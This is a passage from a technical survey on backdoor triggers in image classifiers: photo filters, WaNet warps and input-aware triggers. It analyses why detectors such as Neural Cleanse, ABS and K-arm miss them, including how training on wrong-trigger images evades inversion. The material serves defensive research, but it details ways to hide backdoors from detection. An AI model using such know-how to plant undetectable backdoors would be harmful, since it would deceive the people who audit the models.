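| CIFAR-10, NiN | 90% / 100% | 17% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 100% / 90% | 33% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 90% / 100% | 17% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90% / 100% | 17% | 73% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 98% / 100% | 22% | 78% |
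| GTSRB, VGG | 100% / 100% | 33% | 60% |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 100% / 98% | 33% | 67% |

The ABS and Neural Cleanse figures measure different things. An inverted trigger that works on 90% of images is strong evidence of a backdoor only if clean models yield nothing similar. In two groups of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the best inverted trigger worked on 80% of images. Some of the triggers from clean models resembled deer antlers and made the models label images "deer". Liu and colleagues report that most clean models scored much lower, and that clean and backdoored models separate well.

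The two Neural Cleanse columns give the fairer comparison because they use the same method and criterion. Detection drops from 60–78% for patches to 17–33% for filters. The patch rates are low for this type of trigger because most of the patches covered about 6% of the image. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected every patch covering up to 4% of the image but none covering more than 6%.

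Liu and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse does not apply to filters, but its success rate of 17% to 33% on them is too high to be luck. When they ran it on clean models with default settings and one image per class, it raised a false alarm on at most 15% of them. If each false alarm had picked one of ten labels at random, it would have hit the right label in about 1.5% of models. The higher observed rate suggests that a minority of filter backdoors did produce a small mask that the search could find.

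Tuning results also suggest that the default search may have missed a small mask in some models with filter backdoors. With a learning rate ten times higher, detection of filter backdoors in ResNet models rose from 17% to 67%, while false alarms on clean models rose from 15% to 30%. False alarms are unlikely to explain the improvement, because random ones at that rate would rarely name the right label. However, each group contained only six filter models.

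### Filters in the TrojAI rounds

IARPA's TrojAI programme added filter triggers in the second round of its competition. The dataset page, NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* (2020), describes 1,104 training models that classify invented traffic signs placed on photographs of roads. Half of them have a backdoor, whose trigger is either a coloured polygon on the sign or one of five Instagram filters over the whole image: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo or Toaster. Reese and colleagues single out the filters because they challenge many inversion methods' assumption that a trigger is a compact patch. Some of the backdoors affect all classes and others only one or two, so many of the models pose a second obstacle to a search for one change that works on every class.

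Mask-based detectors mostly did not address filter triggers. K-arm keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but divides the search into short rounds and spends most of them on the labels whose masks are shrinking fastest. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) declares filter triggers out of scope and omits them from its main comparison. It also reports that Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit in all four competition rounds, so Neural Cleanse has no official scores on these models.

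K-arm's leaderboard scores include filters, and its AUC in the second round was 0.90. The AUC over a mixture of backdoors is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by their shares. Filters made up half of the backdoored training models, and NIST drew the test models from the same distribution. Even if K-arm had separated every polygon model perfectly from the clean ones, it would still have needed an AUC of about 0.80 on filter models to average 0.90. A method that could not detect filters at all would have scored at most 0.75.

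The size of the filters does not easily explain this result. K-arm flags a model if the smallest mask norm is below 300, while a 30% wash on these 224 × 224 images has a mask norm of more than 15,000. Either many filter models had shortcuts at least fifty times smaller than such a wash, or the submission detected those models by some means other than a small mask. It is impossible to tell which from a pooled score.

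In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give separate figures for filters. They ran ABS with its filter search, then added a second check, symmetric feature differencing, to remove false alarms. The check compares the victim class, whose images the trigger changes, with the target class, which the model then assigns to them. It finds the smallest set of internal features that must be swapped between the two classes to swap their labels. It then finds the features that distinguish victim-class images with the inverted trigger from those without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger merely adds features that normally distinguish the classes, and the check dismisses it as natural.

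| TrojAI round | Filter models detected by ABS | Clean models flagged by ABS | Filter models detected after the check | Clean models flagged after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 204 | 32 |
| 3 | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 149 | 39 |
| 4 | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 242 | 46 |

In all three rounds, ABS detected most of the filter backdoors but also flagged more than half of the clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues set ABS up to catch as many backdoors as possible, so that their own check would have many false alarms to remove. These rates are therefore not the best ABS can achieve. Still, the filter search flagged more clean models than the polygon search in every round, for example 293 against 218 in the second.

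A search that can express filters can also find filters that send images of one clean class to another. Ordinary classifiers are highly sensitive to colour changes. In tests with 200 images per model, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, found that clean CIFAR-10 models recognised only 30% to 35% of images after an Instagram filter. Some traffic signs in the competition also differ mainly in colour, such as a red or a white border, and recolouring may be enough to turn one into the other. The filter search relies less on the premise about the trigger's form, but more on the premise that clean labels have no comparable shortcut.

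The check restores much of the distinction without relying on the trigger's size. In the second round it removed 89% of the false alarms on clean models and lost 22% of the detected filter backdoors, raising accuracy from 63% to 87%. The published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), compares it with Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-arm on four attacks with large or varying triggers, including one that uses filters. The three older detectors reached 50% to 70% accuracy, and the new method reached 80% to 88%.

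### A trigger in the style of a sunset

Cheng and colleagues designed a trigger that is more complicated than a filter. They trained a style-transfer network on photographs of sunrises and sunsets, so that it redraws a picture to look as if the scene were in that light. The network's effect on a pixel depends on the surrounding scene as well as the pixel's own colour, so neither a mask nor a fixed colour rule can express it.

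When Cheng and colleagues trained a backdoor on this trigger in the ordinary way, the model learned a simpler feature, and a plain filter that gave pictures a purplish tint also activated the backdoor. They explain that the tint was one of many features in the triggered images and was enough by itself to predict the target label, so training did not push the model to learn the others. ABS could then detect the model by inverting a colour change equivalent to the purple filter, even though it could not express the attacker's own trigger.

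Cheng and colleagues' second step suppresses these simpler features. They look for neurons that respond very differently to clean and triggered images, and train another network to produce images that activate those neurons. They then train the model further on these wrong-trigger images so that it learns to ignore the simple feature. The model may then learn another simple feature, so they repeat the procedure. In their example, the first two rounds mostly removed colour filters, and the features left in the third were subtler.

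Before this suppression, ABS detected five of the nine models: all three on CIFAR-10, two of three on GTSRB and none of the three on larger images. Afterwards it detected none, though the backdoors still worked on most triggered images. This is good evidence that ABS had been finding a simplified version of the trigger. ABS missed the other four models even without suppression, perhaps because their simplest feature was already too complex for its filter search or involved several neurons.

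Neural Cleanse flagged none of the nine attacked models. Their anomaly indices ranged from 1.31 to 1.92, below the threshold of 2. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger covering the whole image, which requires a very large mask. But the patch experiments showed that a large trigger does not guarantee a large inverted mask. Here, the suppression may have removed whatever small shortcut the model had first learned. They report no scores from before the suppression, so their results cannot separate the effect of the trigger from that of the additional training.

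### Whether a filter leaves a small mask behind

The purple filter shows that a model can learn a simpler shortcut than the attacker's trigger, but that shortcut may not have a smaller mask. The filter takes only a few numbers to describe, yet at 30% opacity on a 32 × 32 image its mask norm is about 307, the same as for any other full-image filter at that opacity. ABS can detect it because its search rewards similarity to the original picture. Neural Cleanse can detect it only if a small patch or a very faint haze also activates the backdoor.

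The experiments in *ABS* suggest that ordinary training sometimes produces a small shortcut but often does not. Liu and colleagues did not try to train away small shortcuts, yet Neural Cleanse at its default settings missed between two thirds and five sixths of their filter backdoors. A filter backdoor can therefore evade detection without such suppression. Because tuning Neural Cleanse raised its detection rate, it is unclear how many of the missed models lacked a small mask and how many had one that gradient descent failed to reach.

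Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues hints at what such shortcuts might look like. They retrained backdoored models on images with adversarial changes of at most five brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, to make the models insensitive to changes of that size. Patch backdoors still worked almost as well as before, and sunset backdoors still worked on at least 94% of images. The success rate of ordinary filter backdoors fell from about 99% to 42–44% on GTSRB and 63–87% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the filter models had learned fragile features, which small changes to the pixels can disturb.

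If a small change can also imitate those features, a faint haze might activate the backdoor in place of the filter. On a mid-grey 32 × 32 image, a haze of five brightness steps has a mask norm of about 41, just above the released traffic-sign model's cut-off. Such a haze would be far smaller than a 30% wash, and small differences between models could determine whether the test flags it. This would fit Neural Cleanse's mixed results on filters. However, the retraining used changes computed separately for each image, and whether one haze would work on all of them remains untested. Inversion methods that allow a wider range of triggers, such as *UNICORN*, don't depend on such a haze existing because they can search for the filter itself.

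## Warping triggers: WaNet

A warp shifts the content of a picture by small amounts that vary from place to place, as if the picture were printed on a slightly stretched rubber sheet. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses such a warp as a backdoor trigger. Most earlier triggers added something to the picture, such as a patch, stripes or a faint second image, whereas a warp only moves what is already there. Nguyen and Tran argue that people easily notice added content but are bad at recognising small geometric changes.

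The attacker fixes one displacement field M and uses it on every picture. The field holds a small offset for each position p, and the warped picture takes its value at p from the original at the offset position:

x'(p) = x(p + M(p))

The offset is usually a fraction of a pixel, so p + M(p) falls between pixels, and the new value is a weighted average of the nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). To make the field smooth, Nguyen and Tran draw random offsets for a coarse grid of points and interpolate between them. In their main experiments, the offsets at those points average about half a pixel along each axis. They avoid simple rotations and changes of perspective because a clean photograph taken from another angle could look the same as a triggered one.

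Like a photo filter, the warp is a shared trigger, because the attacker applies the same rule to every image. The difficulty for Neural Cleanse therefore comes from the warp's form and size, not from a rule that varies between images.

### Why no mask and pattern can reproduce a warp

Take the same position in two greyscale pictures, and suppose the pixel there has the value 0.5 in both. In the first picture its left neighbour is 0.2 and its right neighbour 0.8. In the second the neighbours are the other way round. A field that samples half a pixel to the left averages the pixel with its left neighbour, which gives

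- (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 in the first picture
- (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 in the second.

The pixel is 0.5 in both pictures, so the mask formula gives (1 − m) × 0.5 + mΔ in both, and no choice of m and Δ can produce 0.35 in one and 0.65 in the other. Allowing mask values outside the range from 0 to 1 would let the formula reproduce the contrast boost discussed earlier, but it doesn't help here. The formula fails on sepia for a similar reason, although sepia depends on the pixel's other colour channels and a warp depends on its neighbours.

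In this example, the formula comes closest to the two targets by leaving the original value of 0.5 unchanged, which misses each target by 0.15. Any other output misses at least one of them by more.

The same reasoning applies to any small warp. To a first approximation, the change at each position is

x(p + M(p)) − x(p) ≈ ∇x(p) · M(p)

where ∇x(p) is the image gradient, which measures how quickly brightness changes in each direction at p. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, use this relation to find small deformations that fool clean classifiers. The offset M(p) is the same for every picture, but the gradient depends on the content. If the picture gets brighter in the direction of the offset, the warp brightens the pixel. If it gets darker, the warp darkens the pixel, and in a flat area such as a clear sky almost nothing changes. The change that a mask makes, m(Δ − x), depends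 only on the pixel's own value.

A rough calculation shows how little of a warp a mask can capture. Suppose that, across many pictures, neighbouring positions have the same average brightness μ and the same spread, and that their correlation is ρ. The mask and pattern that imitate a half-pixel shift with the smallest mean squared error are then

m = (1 − ρ)/2 and Δ = μ

which fade the picture very slightly towards the average. They account for a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the mean squared change that the shift causes. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, and with a correlation of 0.95 the share is 2.5%. A mask and pattern can therefore hardly even approximate the warp across many pictures.

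For a single picture, the mask-and-pattern formula can reproduce any warp, but the mask may be large. Darkening a pixel from 0.5 to 0.35 requires a mask value of at least 0.3. About 127 such pixels, an eighth of a 32 × 32 picture, would bring the mask's norm to 38, the cut-off in the released traffic-sign model.

Pixels near edges can change this much even when the warp is barely visible. Alaifari and colleagues deformed photographs from ImageNet until two classifiers mislabelled them. The largest displacement in each picture averaged no more than 0.6 pixels, yet the largest change in a pixel's value averaged about a fifth of the full range. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) explains that researchers therefore usually judge the similarity of spatially transformed images by the size of the displacement field instead of the pixel changes.

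WaNet's trigger is small when measured by how far it moves pixels, but that displacement does not correspond to any one mask norm across images. A warp can therefore be stealthy without having a small mask, contrary to what Wang and colleagues assumed.

### The 2021 results

Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet backdoors with a single target label on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, GTSRB traffic signs and CelebA celebrity faces. For CelebA, they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile) into eight classes. The training data included wrong-trigger images, made with warps other than the trigger warp.

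| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on images with a wrong warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The attacker's warp worked on nearly every image, while the wrong warps hardly affected the model's accuracy. Eight CIFAR-10 models with different random fields had an average success rate of 99.4%, so the result did not depend on the particular field chosen.

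Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for a clean model. The all-to-all versions that Nguyen and Tran trained also passed, but the search would probably miss an all-to-all backdoor with any trigger.

When Nguyen and Tran weakened the warping field or made its grid very coarse, the attack success rate dropped. They explain that the warped images then look almost like clean ones, so the model treats their changed labels as labelling errors. The warp was also harder to implant than a patch in *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers. At the highest share of poisoned training data, it worked on at most 59% of images, compared with 99% for a patch. In *CLIP-Inspector*, however, the warp worked on 80% to 99% of images from classes used in training, depending on the dataset.

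Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could see the warp by mixing 25 traffic-sign images with warped copies of them and asking 40 people whether each image was genuine. They first taught the participants how the attack works and what to look for. The participants gave the wrong answer 28.0% of the time, compared with between 2.6% and 7.7% for four older triggers (a patch, a blended image, stripes and a reflection).

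Participants misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so the warp was hard to see but not invisible. The warped images they recognised most often included a round sign that was not quite circular and a sign with a slightly curved edge. They also mistook 17.4% of the genuine signs for altered ones.

This study measures a different kind of stealth from the anomaly index, since Neural Cleanse never uses triggered images.

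### Training on the warp alone

The experiments on sunset backdoors could not separate the effect of the trigger from that of the additional training. Nguyen and Tran could separate the two for warps because they also trained models without the wrong-trigger images. In those models, the attacker's warp worked about as often and accuracy on clean images was similar, but Neural Cleanse now detected the backdoor.

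They compared the inverted triggers of three CIFAR-10 models for the label "airplane":

- In a clean model, the inverted trigger had the rough shape of an airplane and was large enough to overwrite the content of any picture.
- In a model trained on the attacker's warp alone, it consisted of a few scattered points and was far smaller.
- In a model that had also trained on wrong-trigger images, it again resembled the clean model's trigger.

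MNIST and GTSRB showed the same contrast, and so did a second target label on all three datasets.

Nguyen and Tran conclude that the model trained on the warp alone had learned pixel-level artifacts, small traces that warping leaves in the image, rather than the warp itself. A mask and pattern cannot reproduce the warp, but altering a few pixels was enough to activate the backdoor.

The model could take this shortcut because of its training data. Without wrong-trigger images, every picture with the attacker's warp has the target label, and no other picture has a similar warp. Any trace of the warp is then enough to predict the label, so learning the whole displacement field adds little. The purplish tint gave the sunset models a similar shortcut. Wrong-trigger images make the shortcut unreliable because they have similar traces but keep their correct labels. Nguyen and Tran had already used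 such images in their input-aware attack of 2020.

### What the artifacts might be

Nguyen and Tran infer the artifacts from the scattered points but do not identify them. The interpolation may cause them. *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) describes how image forensics uses traces of interpolation. Interpolation makes pixels depend on their neighbours in a regular pattern, which can reveal that someone has resized or rotated part of a picture.

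A warp also blurs some places more than others. If the sampling point lies halfway between two pixels with independent noise, averaging them halves the noise variance. A quarter of the way along, the variance falls to 62.5%, and with no offset it does not change. Since the field is fixed, these differences in sharpness appear in the same places in every warped picture. They would give the model a cue that does not depend on the image gradient.

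However, interpolation alone is probably too general a cue, because clean images had been resampled too. Nguyen and Tran resized all the traffic signs to 32 × 32 pixels and randomly rotated the training pictures. The model may have relied on traces at particular positions or on some other regularity. It is also unclear why scattered coloured points would imitate a blur. The ablation shows that a small mask could activate the backdoor, but not which trace of the warp the mask replaced.

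Another experiment fits the view that full training teaches the model something more robust. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model still recognised 98% of the clean pictures, and the backdoor worked on 96% of the warped ones. Photographing a screen alters nearly every pixel and would disturb fine traces of interpolation, but the displaced shapes remain. The same test on a model trained on the warp alone would show whether its shortcut is more fragile.

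It is less certain how precisely the model learned the attacker's own field. In their conference slides, Nguyen and Tran say the wrong-trigger images are meant to "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field". But in the paper's formula, a wrong warp is the attacker's field plus a separate random offset at each pixel. The attacker's warp is smooth and the wrong ones are jagged, so a model could tell them apart by smoothness. High accuracy on the jagged warps therefore doesn't show that a different smooth warp would fail to activate the backdoor.

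This uncertainty hardly affects the explanation of why Neural Cleanse fails. Other smooth warps are no easier to express with a mask than the attacker's, so even if the backdoor responds to many of them, there could still be no small mask that triggers it.

The ablation also leaves open whether wrong-trigger images remove the small shortcut, so that no small mask works any more, or only make it harder to find by narrowing the range of changes that activate the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues showed that gradient descent has more trouble when triggers close to the real one don't work. The inverted triggers don't show which explanation is right, because in both cases the search would end on the same large, airplane-like shape that it finds in a clean model. Under either explanation, the change comes from the training, since the attacker's warp was the same with and without the wrong-trigger images.

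### Why the CelebA result is weaker evidence

Nguyen and Tran left CelebA out of their comparison of inverted triggers. On that dataset, the masks were too sparse and small for people to interpret in both clean and backdoored models. They attribute this to the subtle differences between faces. This is plausible given the classes, since changing a few pixels around the mouth might switch the classifier's output from neutral to smiling.

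If clean labels have such small masks, they already undermine the premise that the trigger is much smaller than any change leading to a clean label, whatever trigger the attacker uses. Suppose the median norm in a face model were 10 and the scaled deviation 4. The test would then flag only labels with a norm below 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, which is the norm of a mask with two opaque pixels, so a target label with an unusually easy shortcut could still pass.

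An index below 2 on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that a warp, or training on wrong-trigger images, defeated the search. The other three datasets provide better evidence, because the search found large masks for their clean models and small masks for their models trained on the warp alone.

### Whether warps escape because they are not patches

Nguyen and Tran explain that WaNet passes Neural Cleanse because it relies on warping, "a different mechanism compared with patch-based blending". They extend the argument to other defences, which they say all assume that the trigger is a patch. Their own ablation shows that this explanation is incomplete, because Neural Cleanse detected models with warping triggers when they were trained without wrong-trigger images.

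The mask-and-pattern form still matters because, as with filters, nothing guarantees that a small mask exists. Detection therefore depends on what else the model has learned to respond to. Training without wrong-trigger images happened to leave a small mask that works, and adding those images either removed it or kept the search from finding it.

Training can cause the test to miss even a patch trigger. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *BELT* that patch backdoors also stayed below an index of 2 when the training data included imperfect copies of the patch with correct labels. A small mask, the patch itself, still exists for such a model, so the test must fail because the search doesn't find it.

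Findings about warps should not be generalized to every trigger that a mask cannot express. Neural Cleanse missed most filter backdoors even when the models were trained without wrong-trigger images, so ordinary training seems to have left a small shortcut that inversion could find more often with warps than with filters. However, the warp and filter experiments used different networks and settings, so the type of trigger may not be the only cause of the difference.

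Papers still commonly attribute the failure to the mask-and-pattern form. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) states that a mask and pattern cannot represent triggers like WaNet's, and *UNICORN* makes the same point about static pixel patterns. Both are right about this limitation and use it to motivate searches that can also recover warps. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) is more cautious, stating that Neural Cleanse "can miss" triggers that spread across the input, such as warps. None of these statements mentions that Neural Cleanse had caught the warp when the model trained on it alone.

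The omission affects how later tests should be read, because "WaNet" usually refers to the warp and the wrong-trigger images together. The 2026 experiments in *CLIP-Inspector* still use the original proportions of 70% clean images, 10% with the attacker's warp and 20% with a wrong one. BackdoorBench, a library for comparing attacks and defences, includes a version with a separate setting for the share of wrong-trigger images. A detector's score on "WaNet" therefore reflects both the warp and the training with wrong-trigger images. Separating the two effects would require also testing the detector on models trained without those images.

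## Triggers generated for each image: the input-aware attack

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), published a year before WaNet, always uses a mask and a pattern as its trigger but generates a different pair for each image. Filters and warps instead apply one rule to every image, and a mask and a pattern cannot express that rule.

A small neural network, the generator, takes a clean picture x and returns a mask m(x) and a pattern Δ(x). The triggered picture is

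x' = (1 − m(x))x + m(x)Δ(x)

Neural Cleanse searches for changes of exactly this form, so the premise about form holds for each image taken alone. The premise of sharing fails because the attacker has no single trigger T that sends all images to the target label. Without T, the bound s(t) ≤ |T| no longer applies, and the attack itself sets no upper limit on the size of the smallest shared mask.

The attack doesn't depend on its triggers being hard to see. Nguyen and Tran call the patterns unnatural and leave less conspicuous ones to future work.

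### Why the search cannot take one picture at a time

If a defender computes a separate mask for each picture, a small mask is no longer a sign of a backdoor, because a small change can fool even a clean classifier on a single picture. Nguyen and Tran count this among the attack's advantages, since triggers that vary by picture are hard to distinguish from the adversarial noise that all such networks are vulnerable to.

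A defender who no longer assumes that images share one trigger therefore needs another sign of a backdoor. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses the distribution of wrong labels instead of the size of a mask. It alters each picture separately to make the classifier wrong, without choosing which wrong label it gives. With changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, an infected model's errors concentrate on the target label, while a clean model's errors do not clearly favor any label. With 32 steps, nearly every picture is misclassified and the difference between the two models disappears.

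### Diversity and non-reusability

Nguyen and Tran define their attack by two conditions. Write g(x) for the trigger that the generator makes from x, and B(x, t) for the picture x with trigger t added. *Diversity* requires some ε > 0 such that, for any two different pictures,

‖g(x_i) − g(x_j)‖ / ‖x_i − x_j‖ > ε

The more two pictures differ, the more their triggers must differ. *Non-reusability* requires that a trigger made from one picture does nothing on another:

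f(B(x_i, g(x_j))) = y_i for i ≠ j

where y_i is the correct label of x_i. To teach the classifier this second condition, Nguyen and Tran trained it on wrong-trigger images, here pictures with a trigger made from another picture. These made up about 10% of the training examples. Another 10% carried their own trigger and had the target label, and the rest were clean.

Non-reusability already implies that triggers differ between images. Suppose images A and B had the same trigger, and A's correct label is not the target label. The classifier would have to give A the target label because the trigger is A's own, and also give A its correct label because the trigger is B's, which is impossible. Diversity adds only a minimum distance between triggers, and it is mainly useful in training, where it stops the generator from producing the same pattern for every image.

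### The 2020 results

Nguyen and Tran trained single-target backdoors on three datasets. In the last column of the table, each image carries a trigger generated from a different image.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on wrong-trigger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

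The classifier had learned some general relation between a picture and its trigger rather than memorising pairs, since all the pictures in these tests were new to it. Neural Cleanse gave all three models an anomaly index below 2, which classified them as clean. It also classified the all-to-all versions as clean, as expected whatever the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, the model correctly classifies 88.16% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image, so triggers rarely work on other images. Even if the model labeled all the misclassified images "airplane", the target class, these triggers would work on only about 13% of images from the other nine classes, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires.

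However, the definition covers every pair of pictures, while the test measures an average over random pairs. Suppose that 7% of the generated triggers worked on every picture and the other 93% worked only on their own. Accuracy on wrong-trigger images would then be about

0.93 × 94.65% + 0.07 × 10% = 88.7%

because a trigger that works on everything leaves only the airplanes, a tenth of the test set, correctly labelled. That is close to the measured value. The errors are more likely to be spread over many triggers, and some may occur because a pattern hides part of the object. But the average alone does not exclude a few fully reusable triggers even among those the generator makes.

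### Training without one of the two conditions

Nguyen and Tran also tried training on CIFAR-10 without the diversity term, and the generator produced the same pattern for every picture. The same triggered picture then had both the target label and its correct label in the training data. As a result, the classifier learned nothing, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing.

When trained without wrong-trigger images, the model did as well as before on clean pictures and on pictures with their own trigger. But its accuracy on pictures with a trigger made for another picture fell to about 10%, the score of a classifier that labels them all as airplanes. Neural Cleanse flagged this model with an anomaly index of 9.43.

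The triggers of the flagged model still varied, because the diversity term was still in place. Variation alone therefore doesn't defeat the search, and may even help it. If every generated trigger works on every picture, each of them is a valid solution for the target label, and

s(t) ≤ the smallest |m(x)| over all pictures x

so the search may settle on the smallest trigger the generator ever makes, or on something smaller still.

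*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack with varying triggers. The attacker draws a random pattern or generates one from random noise, then places it at one of several positions. The triggers don't depend on the picture, so each works on any picture. Neural Cleanse classified all the models backdoored this way as clean, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the triggers not being fixed and to every label having a backdoor. The second reason could be enough by itself, because the outlier test needs most labels to be clean. In Nguyen and Tran's ablation, Neural Cleanse easily caught varying but reusable triggers when there was only one target label, which casts doubt on the first reason.

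Wrong-trigger images made the same difference for WaNet, but the WaNet ablation is better evidence of unintended shortcuts. No mask can express a warp, so the small mask that Neural Cleanse found there must have been a by-product of training. In the input-aware ablation, the generator's own triggers can explain the detection, so it is less clear whether ordinary training on these triggers also leaves another small shared trigger, and whether wrong-trigger images would remove it.

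### From non-reusable triggers to no shared trigger

Nguyen and Tran explain the low index by the variation of the trigger, which means that there is "no such small pattern that can activate the attack on all inputs". Their ablation already shows that variation is not the reason. Non-reusability is a better one, but it does not imply their conclusion either. The two statements are:

- **Non-reusability:** no trigger g(x') made by the generator works on a picture other than x'.
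- **No shared shortcut:** no small mask and pattern of any kind work on nearly all pictures.

The generator's triggers are a tiny part of all possible masks and patterns, and the wrong-trigger images train the classifier to ignore only triggers from that part. Training included no correctly labelled images with half a trigger, two overlaid triggers or the average of a thousand triggers. A classifier that ignores single triggers made for other images might still respond to one of these, or to a pattern unlike anything the generator makes. This would not be unusual. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that poisoning a model tends to create several valid triggers besides the intended one.

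Another of Nguyen and Tran's tests suggests that the backdoor doesn't need the exact trigger for each picture. They blurred the triggered CIFAR-10 pictures by averaging over windows of 5 × 5 pixels, and the backdoor still worked on 99.67% of them, although the classifier classified only 35.24% of clean pictures correctly after the same blurring. When they reduced the colours to one bit per channel, the backdoor still worked on 89.94%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of this success may come from pictures that the classifier would classify as airplanes after such treatment anyway. Blurring also changes the picture and its trigger together, so the two may still match.

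There is also evidence that different triggers lead to a common state inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues compared the internal features of clean and triggered CIFAR-10 pictures for six kinds of backdoor, including the input-aware one. In the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the backdoor, most triggered pictures produced similar values, regardless of their other content. A fixed mask and pattern that produced this common state from every picture would be a shared trigger, but the classifier may reach the state only when the change fits the picture.

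### What later searches recovered

FeatureRE, the inversion method that Wang, Mei and colleagues built on this observation, flagged 19 of 20 input-aware models and one of 20 clean ones. It trains a network that can change each picture differently, instead of recovering one pixel mask for all of them, and requires the changed pictures to have nearly the same values in a small set of internal features. It then writes these common values directly into the features of clean pictures and flags a label if the model assigns more than 80% of them to it. The recovered trigger can therefore vary in pixels from picture to picture while producing nearly the same values in those features, much like the attacker's.

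*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also generates a trigger for each image. The success of such methods confirms that a search can find the backdoor when images no longer have to share a trigger in pixel space. It doesn't show whether a small shared mask exists, because these methods don't search for one.

Methods that keep the mask and pattern mostly fail on this attack. In the same comparison, K-arm flagged 2 of the 20 input-aware models and ABS flagged 3, and neither flagged any of the 20 clean ones. A few of the infected models may have had a small shared mask, but so few detections could also be false alarms. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found that Neural Cleanse flagged none of 60 input-aware models.

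*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) searches most directly for a shared trigger. Its method starts with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change meant to fool the classifier on most pictures. To build this perturbation, the method goes through about 300 clean pictures and, whenever the classifier does not yet give one the chosen label, adds the smallest further change that makes it do so. The perturbation only has to work on about 60% of the pictures. The method then rewrites it as a mask and a pattern, combined with the picture as in Neural Cleanse, and refines both while penalising the size of the mask.

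Of 15 input-aware models trained on CIFAR-10, this method flagged all and identified the right target label each time, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. Neither method flagged any of 15 clean models. With ten labels to choose from, 15 correct answers in a row can't be luck. The search applies the same change to every picture, so the target label must differ from the others in a way that a shared change can reveal, even though the attacker's triggers are specific to each picture.

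But the mask norms averaged only 0.13, compared with 47.53 for the clean models, which makes it doubtful that the search recovered a working trigger. If the pattern stays between black and white, a norm of 0.13 means the changes across the whole picture add up to at most 13% of one pixel's range in each colour channel. Such a small change is unlikely to make a model give nearly every picture the same label. The refinement step doesn't require any particular success rate, so the penalty may have shrunk the mask until it no longer worked. Or the search may have allowed pattern values beyond black and white, in which case the norm understates the change. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues do not give the success rates that would show whether the recovered triggers worked.

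In the same experiment, Neural Cleanse's search appears to have failed. Its masks for the input-aware models had an average norm of 0.0, and a mask of zero leaves the picture unchanged, so it cannot send 99% of pictures to a new label. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues observe that the pattern hardly moves from its random starting point, as happens when it is multiplied by a mask close to zero. These 15 misses are therefore weak evidence about whether a small shared mask existed. The failed search may not explain Nguyen and Tran's original result, because they ran Neural Cleanse on their own models and a different implementation can behave differently.

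### An experiment that could exclude a shared trigger

A better test would search for a single mask and pattern from many starting points, including universal perturbations, triggers from the generator and averages of those triggers, then measure how often each result works on pictures not used in the search. It should record the smallest norm found at several success rates, such as 50%, 80% and 99%. A small mask that works on 80% of pictures would be a serious shortcut, but Neural Cleanse would reject it for missing the 99% threshold.

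The same search would have to run on two sets of comparison models. Clean models would show how small a shared mask can be for each label after ordinary training. Models trained without wrong-trigger images would show whether the search can find a shared trigger that certainly exists. If the search found the shared trigger in those models but only masks of ordinary size in the full input-aware models, the result would strongly support Nguyen and Tran's explanation. It would not prove it, since gradient descent can miss a solution in one model that it finds in another.

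Another check is to vary the share of wrong-trigger images in training. When Nguyen and Tran raised it from 2.5% to 50% of the training examples, accuracy on such images rose from 80% to 93%. Running the search across this range would show how the smallest shared mask changes as triggers become less reusable. If the mask's norm grew steadily while its success rate stayed high, training would be removing the small shortcuts. If the search kept finding a small mask from some starting points but not others, the shortcut would still be there, and the low anomaly index would reflect only the difficulty of the search.

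## Invisible steganographic triggers: ISSBA

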